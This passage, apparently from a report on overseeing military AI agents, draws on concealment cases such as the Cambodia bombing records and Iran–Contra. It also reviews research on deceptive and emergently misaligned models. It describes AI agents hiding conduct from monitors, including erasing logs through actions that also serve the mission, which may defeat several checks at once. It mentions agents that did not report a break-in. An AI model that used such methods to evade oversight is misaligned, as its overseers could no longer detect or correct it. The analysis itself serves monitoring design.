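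Alternatively, the operator could run the probe beside the agent and have it send her only a score, which could fit in a single byte. But a skilled agent might be able to alter the score, and an enemy who captured the machine would get the probe too. The operator also could not check from the score whether the probe had flagged concealment from the enemy or from her.

An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that erased itself on an isolated computer might send back no record of its reasoning or internal activity. Its overseers can probe it before it leaves, but Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may find nothing if a model's harmful side is inactive at the time. The Bird Labs model deceived one group of customers but looked honest with the other. An agent that passes an interview at headquarters could likewise behave differently on the enemy's network.

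## Cases in which military secrecy hid conduct from its overseers

Investigators of past abuses of military secrecy had to work from records, witnesses and, often, what the enemy had known all along, because they could not run a probe on an army officer or replay his missions on a cyber range. The four cases below all came to light, so they can show how such concealment fails but not how often it succeeds.

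### The bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969 American B-52 bombers began attacking North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, a neutral country. Over 14 months they made more than 3,600 flights and dropped about 110,000 tons of bombs.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had started planning the secrecy in February with Colonel Ray Sitton, a B-52 expert working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Nation recounts that they needed to hide the raids from Congress while still accounting for the fuel, spare parts and munitions. Kissinger didn't want even the pilots to know where they were bombing. Sitton told him that would not work, so they swore the crews to secrecy instead.

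They used a dual reporting system. Each raid had a cover target in South Vietnam. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought the real targets in a plain envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa Air Base. The crews worked out the coordinates and sent them to the bombers that night. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* reports that Knight then burned every paper that showed where the bombs had fallen, and that the post-strike report gave the coordinates of the cover target. A few officials received the true figures separately.

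The North Vietnamese already knew about the American raids in Cambodia because their soldiers were being bombed. Their government kept quiet because it denied having troops there. The New York Times reported the raids in May 1969. The false coordinates were in classified records that the enemy was not supposed to see, so the people they misled were Americans with clearances, including most of Congress and staff who relied on the Pentagon's figures. In 1973 the Pentagon gave the Senate Armed Services Committee classified bombing records that omitted the raids.

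Officials defended the secrecy by saying that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, tolerated the raids but would have had to protest if Washington admitted them. Sihanouk denied having requested or authorized them, according to *Senate begins investigations into secret bombing of Cambodia*. Even if the officials were right about him, that was a reason to refuse public comment, but not to mislead a Senate committee that could have heard the truth in a closed session, as a few senior members of Congress did.

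Knight exposed the system. He raised his doubts with a superior while in uniform and wrote to a senator after leaving the Air Force. American Heritage recounts that in July 1973, more than four years after the first raid, he testified that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. Melvin Laird, defense secretary at the time of the raids, insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered any falsification. The committee then released a November 1969 memorandum showing that he had approved it, according to TIME's *The World*. The Intercept (2023) reports that when senators asked Kissinger whether he had approved of the secrecy, he answered by justifying the attacks.

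The hearings established that the records were false, but nobody faced serious consequences. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against making the concealment a ground for impeaching Nixon.

### Iran–Contra

In 1984 Congress barred US intelligence agencies from supporting the military campaign of the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the National Security Council staff kept them supplied through private companies and foreign donors. From 1985 the Reagan administration took part in secret arms sales to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. North sent some of the profits to the Contras, and the congressional committees that investigated the affair in 1987 traced about $3.8 million of that money.

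The law required the president to authorize covert actions in a document called a finding and to notify Congress. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding on the arms sales in which he ordered the CIA's director not to notify Congress. An earlier finding had approved the agency's part in a shipment that had already happened. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later tore up the signed copy of that earlier finding because he thought it would embarrass the president. He also testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the money for the Contras so that Reagan could truthfully deny knowing about it. If this is true, Poindexter withheld information from his own commander, who was one of his overseers.

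North and Poindexter argued that leaks could have killed the hostages and that Congress could not keep a secret. The risk to the hostages was real. North cited as an example the leaked details of the 1985 interception of an airliner carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship Achille Lauro. Newsweek responded that North had been one of its sources for that story.

Iran knew who was selling it missiles, and Nicaragua could see that somebody was flying supplies to the rebels. At the hearings, North told John Nields, the House committee's chief counsel, that he didn't see how anyone could tell the American people about the operations without the Soviets finding out. Nields asked whether North had believed that the Soviets already knew about the arms sales. North conceded that he and his colleagues had come to worry that they did.

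In 1985, newspapers described North's work for the Contras, and congressional committees asked about it. North's superiors denied the reports in writing. In August 1986, North gave members of the House Intelligence Committee false assurances in person, and the committee dropped the matter.

Two months later, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a crewman, Eugene Hasenfus, who talked. In November, a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales, about 15 months after the first shipment. North shredded documents, but Justice Department officials found a memorandum in his office that described the payments to the Contras. He and Poindexter also deleted thousands of electronic messages, but investigators recovered many of them from the White House's backup tapes.

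The majority on the congressional committees rejected the defense and attributed the affair to "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law". Most Republican members signed a minority report that described mistakes of judgment and put part of the blame on Congress. Juries convicted North and Poindexter, but appeals courts overturned the convictions because the two men's testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at their trials.

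### The erased special forces server

In 2014 the Royal Military Police opened Operation Northmoor, an investigation into British conduct in Afghanistan. It covered 675 allegations, including claims that special forces had executed unarmed people. It closed in July 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*.

The investigators wanted a complete copy of ITS1, a server at special forces headquarters. Headquarters asked them to wait until it had moved the data to a new system. The BBC reports that they agreed on condition that nobody changed or deleted anything, and that a staff officer accepted this in writing. A contractor then ran a program that permanently erased whatever remained of files that users had deleted. The contractor said this made the transfer faster.

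In December 2016 the lead investigator wrote in his log that nobody could reverse the deletion or find out what had gone. In January he advised recovering the server immediately. His gold commander, the senior officer in charge of the investigation, disagreed. A week later the investigator recorded an instruction to take no action over the deletion or the recovery of data, according to Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action'*. By then the two sides had been negotiating over the server for nearly 15 months. (Forces News places the gold commander at special forces headquarters, but the BBC and the Ministry of Defence's *Operation NORTHMOOR Executive Summary* show that he belonged to the military police.)

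The contractor's explanation concerned speed rather than security, but secrecy still slowed the investigators in other ways. They had to follow a special forces protocol that the two sides interpreted differently, and the Ministry of Defence admits that following it took more effort than normal. Outside reviewers began work on 28 November 2016 but could not start reviewing the team handling the alleged killings until 5 January because of problems with their security clearances.

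Nobody has suggested that the Taliban could read ITS1, so erasing its data probably did not deprive them of any information. Afghan families had made some of the allegations themselves. The erasure deprived the military police of the data, along with anyone who might later have relied on their work.

The officers in charge had earlier warnings about the killings. In 2011 the special forces director's chief of staff alerted a legal adviser to reports of more bodies than weapons after raids. *War Crimes Allegations Against SAS Dismissed in a Day* (Norton-Taylor, 2026) recounts that one such report listed four enemy dead and two weapons. An officer's statement accusing his own soldiers of murder went into a headquarters safe, and an initial internal review took one day. In another case, in 2010, special forces staff wiped a laptop the day before military police could recover it.

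The British government set up the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan in December 2022, after court cases and a BBC investigation. The ministry told the inquiry that no back-ups of ITS1 existed. After public hearings in December 2023 about the deletion, someone came forward with information about where to find them. The inquiry's *Chair's update* (2025) explains that the drives it seized from special forces premises held terabytes of data. The back-ups surfaced about seven years after the erasure.

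The inquiry was still examining the server in January 2026, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair’s opening statement* (2026). The back-ups may be incomplete. For example, a back-up that copied only the files in use at the time would omit any already deleted.

The inquiry has not yet delivered any findings. In September 2026 the ministry disclosed 97 million more documents, according to Reuters' *UK’s SAS killings inquiry hits snag with 97-million new documents* (2026). The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* reports that the ministry later estimated that about 1,200 might be relevant, and that lawyers had already accepted that a report was more likely in 2028. In October a military police investigator accused senior officers of obstructing the murder investigation, according to Overton's *Military police investigator accuses senior officers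 of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (2026).

The records show that headquarters promised to preserve the data and that its contractor erased some of it, but they do not yet show why. The lead investigator wrote that it could have been an error or a breakdown in communication, or a deliberate attempt to keep the data from the police. The inquiry's lawyer also left open whether the erasure was deliberate. An independent expert found that Northmoor was poorly led and inadequately resourced, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*, but bad management by the police does not show what special forces intended.

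### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, sold secrets to Soviet and later Russian intelligence on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. He had legitimate access to the FBI's electronic case files and used it to search for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. A match would have warned him that investigators were getting close. The system recorded his searches, but the FBI did not routinely review those records.

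Hanssen used security as an excuse at least once. In the early 1990s he broke into a senior colleague's computer, then announced that he had done it to show how vulnerable the computer was. His colleagues believed him. When technicians later found a password-cracking program on his own computer, he told them he had needed it to install a printer, and they accepted that too.

Moscow knew it had a source inside US intelligence, although Hanssen withheld his name. In 1993 he approached a Russian officer in person, and Russia complained to the US government. The FBI investigated but didn't identify him. His brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, had told a supervisor in 1990 that he suspected Hanssen of spying, partly because of unexplained cash. The supervisor didn't follow up. Investigators later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer.

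The FBI caught Hanssen by buying his file from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for $7 million. The file contained a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. He pleaded guilty, so no court had to consider his excuses. In a 2003 review of the FBI's performance, the Justice Department's Inspector General attributed Hanssen's long success to persistent weaknesses in the bureau's counterintelligence work and internal security, rejecting the view that it was due to his skill. Hanssen had never taken a polygraph test in more than 20 years at the bureau.

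### Which warnings were available

| Case | What the adversary already knew | False or missing records | Resistance to overseers | Warning from inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | That the raids were happening | False coordinates in classified reports | Incomplete classified records given to the Senate | Knight's doubts |
| Iran–Contra | Iran knew about the sales, Nicaragua about the supply flights | Shredded papers, deleted messages | False denials to committees | Cabinet members opposed the arms sales in private |
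| Special forces server | Families knew who had died, but the Taliban had no known access to the server | Data erased despite a written promise | Months of delay over the server | Officers' emails and a statement accusing soldiers of murder |
| Hanssen | That it had a source inside US intelligence | None needed, because nobody read the search records | Excuses for the break-in and the password program | His brother-in-law's report |

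Asking whether North Vietnam already knew about the raids on Cambodia would have exposed the weak case for keeping them secret, but senators had to suspect the raids before they could ask. In 1969 the New York Times gave overseers reason for suspicion, and they could then have asked for the crews' own accounts of where they had flown.

False entries in classified records are stronger evidence of concealment from overseers, because such records are kept for people on the same side. A planner might falsify one to mislead an enemy spy, but would then need to tell the cleared people who relied on it. However, finding a false entry usually requires a second record to compare it with. In Cambodia, Sitton had designed the system so that the fuel and munitions figures agreed with the false reports.

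Resistance is the easiest of these signs to act on because overseers can notice it without knowing the reason for it. But it can have innocent causes, such as real doubts about an inspector's clearance. The British investigators noticed resistance within months and had the legal power to seize the server, but their own senior officer told them not to. The House Intelligence Committee had the authority to call more witnesses, but chose to believe North.

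Warnings from insiders went unheeded in all four cases. Hanssen's brother-in-law and Knight both went to a superior first, without result. Knight's complaint had an effect only when he took it to a senator, outside the chain of command.

The evidence that eventually mattered was often a copy that the people hiding something did not control. North shredded his papers but forgot, or couldn't reach, the back-up tapes. Hanssen could search the FBI's files but not the file in Moscow. The drives from ITS1 may turn out to be another example. After the Vault 7 leak, the CIA had much less evidence to work with because it had logged so little.

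### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent's overseers can keep copies of its logs where neither the agent nor its commander can delete them. They can also treat an agent's search for its own name, its monitoring rules or its investigators' files as suspicious, and have someone read the record of such searches. An agent may have an innocent reason to look, such as finding out why a safeguard blocked a command, but it should have to ask for that information so that overseers don't have to guess later why it looked.

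The Cambodia case involves a different danger, since the people who falsified the records were following orders. An agent told to file false coordinates might do so without intending to deceive anyone. Its commander would be hiding something, so retraining the agent would not help. A check against the operations security plan would help only if someone outside the operation did it.

Human motives apply less well to AI agents. Hanssen wanted money, and North believed in his cause. An agent has no bank account for a colleague to notice, and it may conceal its conduct because of a quirk of training unlike either man's motive. Overseers who look for greed or resentment in an agent could miss the actual cause.

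Investigators have a great advantage with an AI agent because they can replay its decisions, which they could not do with North's in November 1986. Suppose they have saved the model and everything it had read when it wrote its final report on the logistics mission. They could have it write the report 1,000 times. If it left out the civilian firm in 3 reports, the original omission might have been a fluke, whereas 700 omissions would point to a stable tendency. They could then change one fact, such as who would read the report, and see whether the number fell. But a replay needs the saved material, which a self-erasing agent may not leave. Replays also show what the agent tends to do, which doesn't fully explain why it left out the firm the first time.

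The other great difference is the loss of witnesses. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will do so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 10% with ten. The secret bombing of Cambodia needed radar crews, pilots and couriers, any of whom might have written to a senator. A mission that AI agents carried out under a handful of officers would need far fewer people. Adding more agents might not replace those potential whistleblowers, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. None of OpenAI's agents told a human about the break-in at Hugging Face.

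Some of the few that considered reporting saw no easy way to do it, so a system should at least provide one. The agent could have a command that sends a report to an inspector outside its chain of command, and instructions on when to use it. A second model, preferably from another developer, could read the agent's records and use the same command. Overseers could test both models by inserting an order to falsify a report into an exercise and counting how often each alerted the inspector. Good results would not prove that either would do so on a real mission, but a model that stayed silent in the exercise should not be relied on to report falsification as Major Knight did.

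An agent that reports too readily would overwhelm the inspector with false alarms. The system also has to fix the inspector's address in advance so that an enemy cannot pose as the inspector. The inspector, not the commander, should control whether the reporting channel stays open, because a commander who wanted to file false reports would have a strong reason to close it.

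## Conditions that defeat several signals at once

Overseers can often compensate for one weak signal by checking another. For instance, if an agent's report leaves out an intrusion, captured network traffic may show it. But some conditions weaken several signals at once, and then more checks add little.

### Actions that serve the mission and blind the overseer

A dual-effect action, such as removing traces from the adversary's host, does not by itself show whether the agent is protecting the mission or covering up the break-in at the civilian firm.

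An agent that hid things from its overseers only in this way would set off few alarms. The action is routine, so an anomaly detector would not flag it. The enemy and the overseers both lose information, and the plan permits the removal. If a cleared overseer asks, the agent can list the action and give a true military reason, so its account matches the records and contains no false statement for a probe to detect. An experiment on a cyber range might still reveal the aim, but a real mission nearly always has an enemy to hide from.

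Watching for longer doesn't help either. If every agent removes its traces in every session, the likelihood ratio is still 1 after a thousand sessions.

Overseers can do better by giving the agent a choice that would reveal its aim. Suppose it has a safe link and can erase everything immediately or first send the operator an encrypted copy of its log. If its orders don't mention the copy, a well-behaved agent might skip it half the time, while an agent with something to hide would always skip it. A missing copy then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If the orders require the copy, and faults stop a well-behaved agent from sending it in 1% of sessions, the ratio rises to 100.

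In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the work required suppressing logs in 6,000. If the agent could send a separate copy in 90% of those, only 600 would remain ambiguous. An agent that wanted to hide something from its overseers could do it only in those 600, which might be the sessions on computers with no outside connection. The commander should therefore decide in advance which computers the agent may enter without being able to send a copy.

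The DoD rules for cyber red teams require a real-world example of a dual-effect action. After a test, the host organization must destroy technical references that list the team's network addresses and signatures. This presumably stops defenders from recognizing the team next time, but it would also hinder anyone who later investigated the team. However, the organization must tell a separate headquarters when it has finished resetting the network, so people outside the team know about the destruction. They also still have the team's report on the test.

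### Deciding who counts as friendly

Most of the signals also assume that overseers know who is entitled to observe the agent. If they are wrong, they will misjudge whose loss of information matters and who should have received a full account.

An authorized red team hides from defenders on its own side, but people known as trusted agents know what it is doing. In the US military, officials responsible for a network authorize access to it, and US Cyber Command must explicitly authorize a team to work on another component's network. An AI agent that merely claimed to be a red team would have no trusted agent to vouch for it.

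A counterintelligence inquiry may require hiding information from a monitor who is under suspicion. If investigators suspect that the logistics agent's operator is selling secrets, they might want the agent to keep reporting to her without revealing that they are watching. An official with authority over both the operator and the investigators should approve this for a limited time, and another officer should receive the agent's full reports. The agent must not be able to authorize this itself, because it could then escape any operator's oversight by suspecting her. If it finds evidence against her, it should send that evidence to counterintelligence staff and let them decide what she may see. The inquiry would justify hiding the investigation from her, but not hiding the civilian firm from everyone.

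If an adversary has entered the monitoring system, as intruders did with the phone-tapping software in Greece, the overseers are still friendly but their channel is compromised. An agent that stops writing to it protects the mission but also prevents its operator from seeing what it does. Network defenders should confirm the intrusion from their own evidence, and the commander should decide whether to close the channel. Until a replacement is ready, no overseer may be able to see everything, though the agent can store its entries encrypted with the operator's key. The command needs a second channel from the start, because a warning sent through the compromised system would alert the intruder. The intruder could also send the agent a false order to stop reporting, so the agent should confirm any such order over the second channel.

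Coalition partners may each have a right to only part of the record. Suppose an agent contacts 200 systems. One ally may see the entries for 120 and another may see 110, with 50 open to both. Together they can see 180, and each may assume that the other can see the remaining 20. The governments have to agree on access before the mission, and they could require that each entry be readable by at least one person outside the mission team. A joint inspector who could read all 200 would be better, but allies may not want to reveal their sources to one. Their interests may also conflict. If the civilian firm was in an ally's country, that ally would be both a partner in the mission and a victim of it, and the others would have a reason to keep information from it.

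A commander who orders an agent to withhold something from an inspector creates a harder problem, because the agent is obeying orders. The commander sees everything, so any signal that treats the commander as the only overseer will show nothing wrong.

US law offers a partial model. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, the secretary of defense may block an investigation by the department's Inspector General that requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence, among other subjects. The secretary must first determine that national security requires it. The Inspector General then has 30 days to inform several congressional committees, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons. The law therefore allows someone to keep information from the inspector, but Congress has to learn that it happened. It gives this power to the secretary and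 not to a mission commander. (Other military inspectors work under different rules.)

An agent could similarly tell the inspector that it had orders to withhold something, name the person who gave them, and keep the withheld entries in a sealed log. The inspector could then find out whether that person had the authority to give those orders. The U.S. Code also forbids reprisals against employees who take complaints to an inspector general, and it counts members of the armed forces as Defense Department employees for this purpose. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a member of the armed forces, so that provision would not stop a commander from having it retrained after it informed an inspector. The command could prevent this by requiring the inspector's consent to such retraining.

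### Concealment as a habit

An agent may also hide information without targeting anyone in particular. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model answered questions as if the user were a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender. The training did not single out anyone for the model to deceive.

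A military agent could have a fixed habit of erasing its records. An experiment on a cyber range would correctly show that the habit was aimed at neither the enemy nor the agent's overseers. But if the agent erased its records in 60% of sessions and something went wrong in ten sessions, its overseers would lose the records of six of those ten on average. They therefore need to set a minimum amount of evidence that must survive, whatever the agent's aim.

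It can be hard to tell where a model's habit came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* compares a model that knows only its role with one that also has an objective and a reason to hide something. Even if the first model deceived, that would not show that it came up with the strategy itself, because it might have learned the strategy in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

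Further training could also direct a habit of concealment at a particular target. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' reward training made their model respond strongly to monitoring, though the training included no examples of evading oversight. They found almost no sign that the model had recognized the tests.

### Whether approved deception spreads

Training an agent to deceive the enemy would be more dangerous if the deception spread to its reports home. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), bad examples caused dishonest behavior even when they made up as little as 1% of the training data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on such examples increased dishonesty and deception in all four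 models tested. But those examples were wrong or harmful answers that nobody had asked for, whereas a military agent would learn that it had permission to deceive the enemy.

Permission seems to help. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with an instruction that asked for the unwanted behavior, then removed the instruction after training. They trained one model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but misbehaved much less in other settings. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model less overall.

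*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to earn rewards by cheating. When training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, other misconduct stayed close to the level seen in models that never learned to cheat. Training a model on documents with the same message made it believe the message but did not stop the cheating from leading to other misconduct. An Army manual that said deceiving the enemy was acceptable might likewise do less to prevent other misconduct than an instruction attached to each training example.

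This protection has gaps. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on requests for insecure code with a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. GPT-4.1 then gave almost no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

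They also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The training instruction told it to lie only about trivia and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. They later asked it general questions under the same instruction, which ruled out misaligned answers. About 12% of its answers were misaligned anyway if it had trained on its own lies, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's.

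Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" later brought out the same persona. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the setting where misconduct was permitted, and found that negated versions of the instruction often still led to misconduct.

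An order to deceive the adversary but never the operator is much like these instructions, and the agent would have it on every mission. This is a reason for concern, but it is only indirect evidence, because the misalignment figures come from answers to general questions. None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to deceive an enemy went on to deceive its commander.

Other results are mixed. In small tests reported in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), training customer-service models to favor the company did not significantly increase deception, and training them for honesty reduced it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) let agents refine their strategies over repeated competitions. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its measured deception density rose from 0.64 to 0.78. A command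 that improved its agents by rewarding successful missions might get a similar result.

One possible remedy is to train on honest and deceptive examples together, each under its own instructions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attaches the permissive instruction only to examples that contain unwanted behavior, and gives clean examples instructions that do not call for it. Military training missions could likewise each include both lies to the enemy and honest reports to headquarters. The paper also cites evidence that a fixed training instruction can make good traits depend on that instruction's wording, so the agent should practice honest reporting under many instructions.

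Other remedies could damage the agent's ability to keep secrets. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains a model to give its ordinary answers even when the triggering instruction returns. If that worked completely on a military agent, the agent would no longer deceive the enemy on command. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tested for such damage with 30 legitimate secrets, such as surprise gifts and passwords. One method of removing deception made two models fail on 28 of the 30, mostly because they dropped their role or refused. After another method, one model failed on 2 and the other on 5, while each had failed on 2 before the training. Overseers may be able to reduce unwanted deception without ruining an agent's cover, although keeping a gift secret is much easier than maintaining a false identity in an enemy network.

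*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the instructions that most strongly revived suppressed behavior produced internal activity closer to that of the original training instruction. To choose which situations to test, overseers could compare the agent's internal activity during reports to headquarters with its activity during training in deception, and start with the reports where the two are most similar.

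### When signals repeat the same evidence

Several signals may all point to monitor-directed concealment without making it much more likely. Suppose overseers start with a suspicion of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and then see three signals that each have a likelihood ratio of 10. If the signals are independent, the overseers can multiply the ratios:

odds after = (1 / 999) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

That gives a probability of about 50%. If the second and third signals only repeat the evidence in the first, the ratios after the first are 1:

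odds after = (1 / 999) × 10 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The probability is then only about 1%. Most cases will fall somewhere in between. If the second signal has a ratio of 3 once the overseers know about the first, and the third has a ratio of 1.5 once they know about both, the combined ratio is 45 and the probability is about 4%.

To judge how much a signal adds, overseers have to know what it depends on.

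| Signal | Depends on knowing what the adversary can see | Depends on records the agent wrote or could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from normal behavior | No | Usually |
| Information lost only by the overseer | Yes | Often, because someone has to notice the action |
| Mismatch with the operations security plan | Yes, for the list of collectors | Often |
| Mismatch between the agent's account and other records | No | Not if the other records are independent |
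| Response to changed sensors on a range | Yes, to copy the adversary's sensors | No, because the experimenters keep their own recordings |
| Reasoning and internal activity | Only to judge a stated military reason | Yes, unless the overseers capture the data themselves |

Suppose the intelligence staff wrongly believe that the adversary cannot read the command server. The agent has evidence of a break-in and thins the log stored there to protect the mission. This appears to deprive only the operator of information, and the plan lists no collector that could have read the log. On a range built from the same intelligence, the adversary cannot read the server either, so thinning the log seems to have no military purpose. All three results count against the agent because of the staff's one mistake. A second intelligence team that listed the adversary's collectors without seeing the first list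 would provide a better check than another test based on that list.

Several checks can also fail together because they rely on the same records. If an agent leaves the civilian firm out of its log and edits its transcript to match, the anomaly detector, the plan check and a probe that replays the transcript may all find nothing. Suppose overseers start with a 10% suspicion, and each clean result would halve the odds if it were independent. Three independent clean results would reduce the suspicion to 1.4%. If all three came from the same falsified record, the overseers should count them as one, which leaves 5.3%.

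*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar calculation for AI safety methods. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. The paper compares seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them and finds a good deal of overlap, especially among methods that fit easily into current training. Dung and Mai describe the comparison as exploratory, and it covers methods of building safer systems, not detecting concealment.

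Suppose five detection methods each miss 30% of monitor-directed concealment. If the methods were independent, only 0.24% of cases would escape all five. But suppose 10% of cases involve dual-effect actions on isolated computers, which none of the methods can detect, and the methods are independent in the rest. Then just over 10% of cases would escape all five. Adding a sixth method with the same blind spot would hardly change that figure, but requiring a separate copy of the log might make some of those cases detectable.

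Overseers can look for shared blind spots by planting 100 acts of concealment in an exercise. If two methods each miss 30 of them, and their misses are independent, about nine should escape both. If 28 escape both, the second method catches only two of the 30 acts the first missed. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable method is often more useful if it fails under different conditions. For example, a method that missed 50 of the 100 acts, independently of the first, would leave only about 15 undetected by both.
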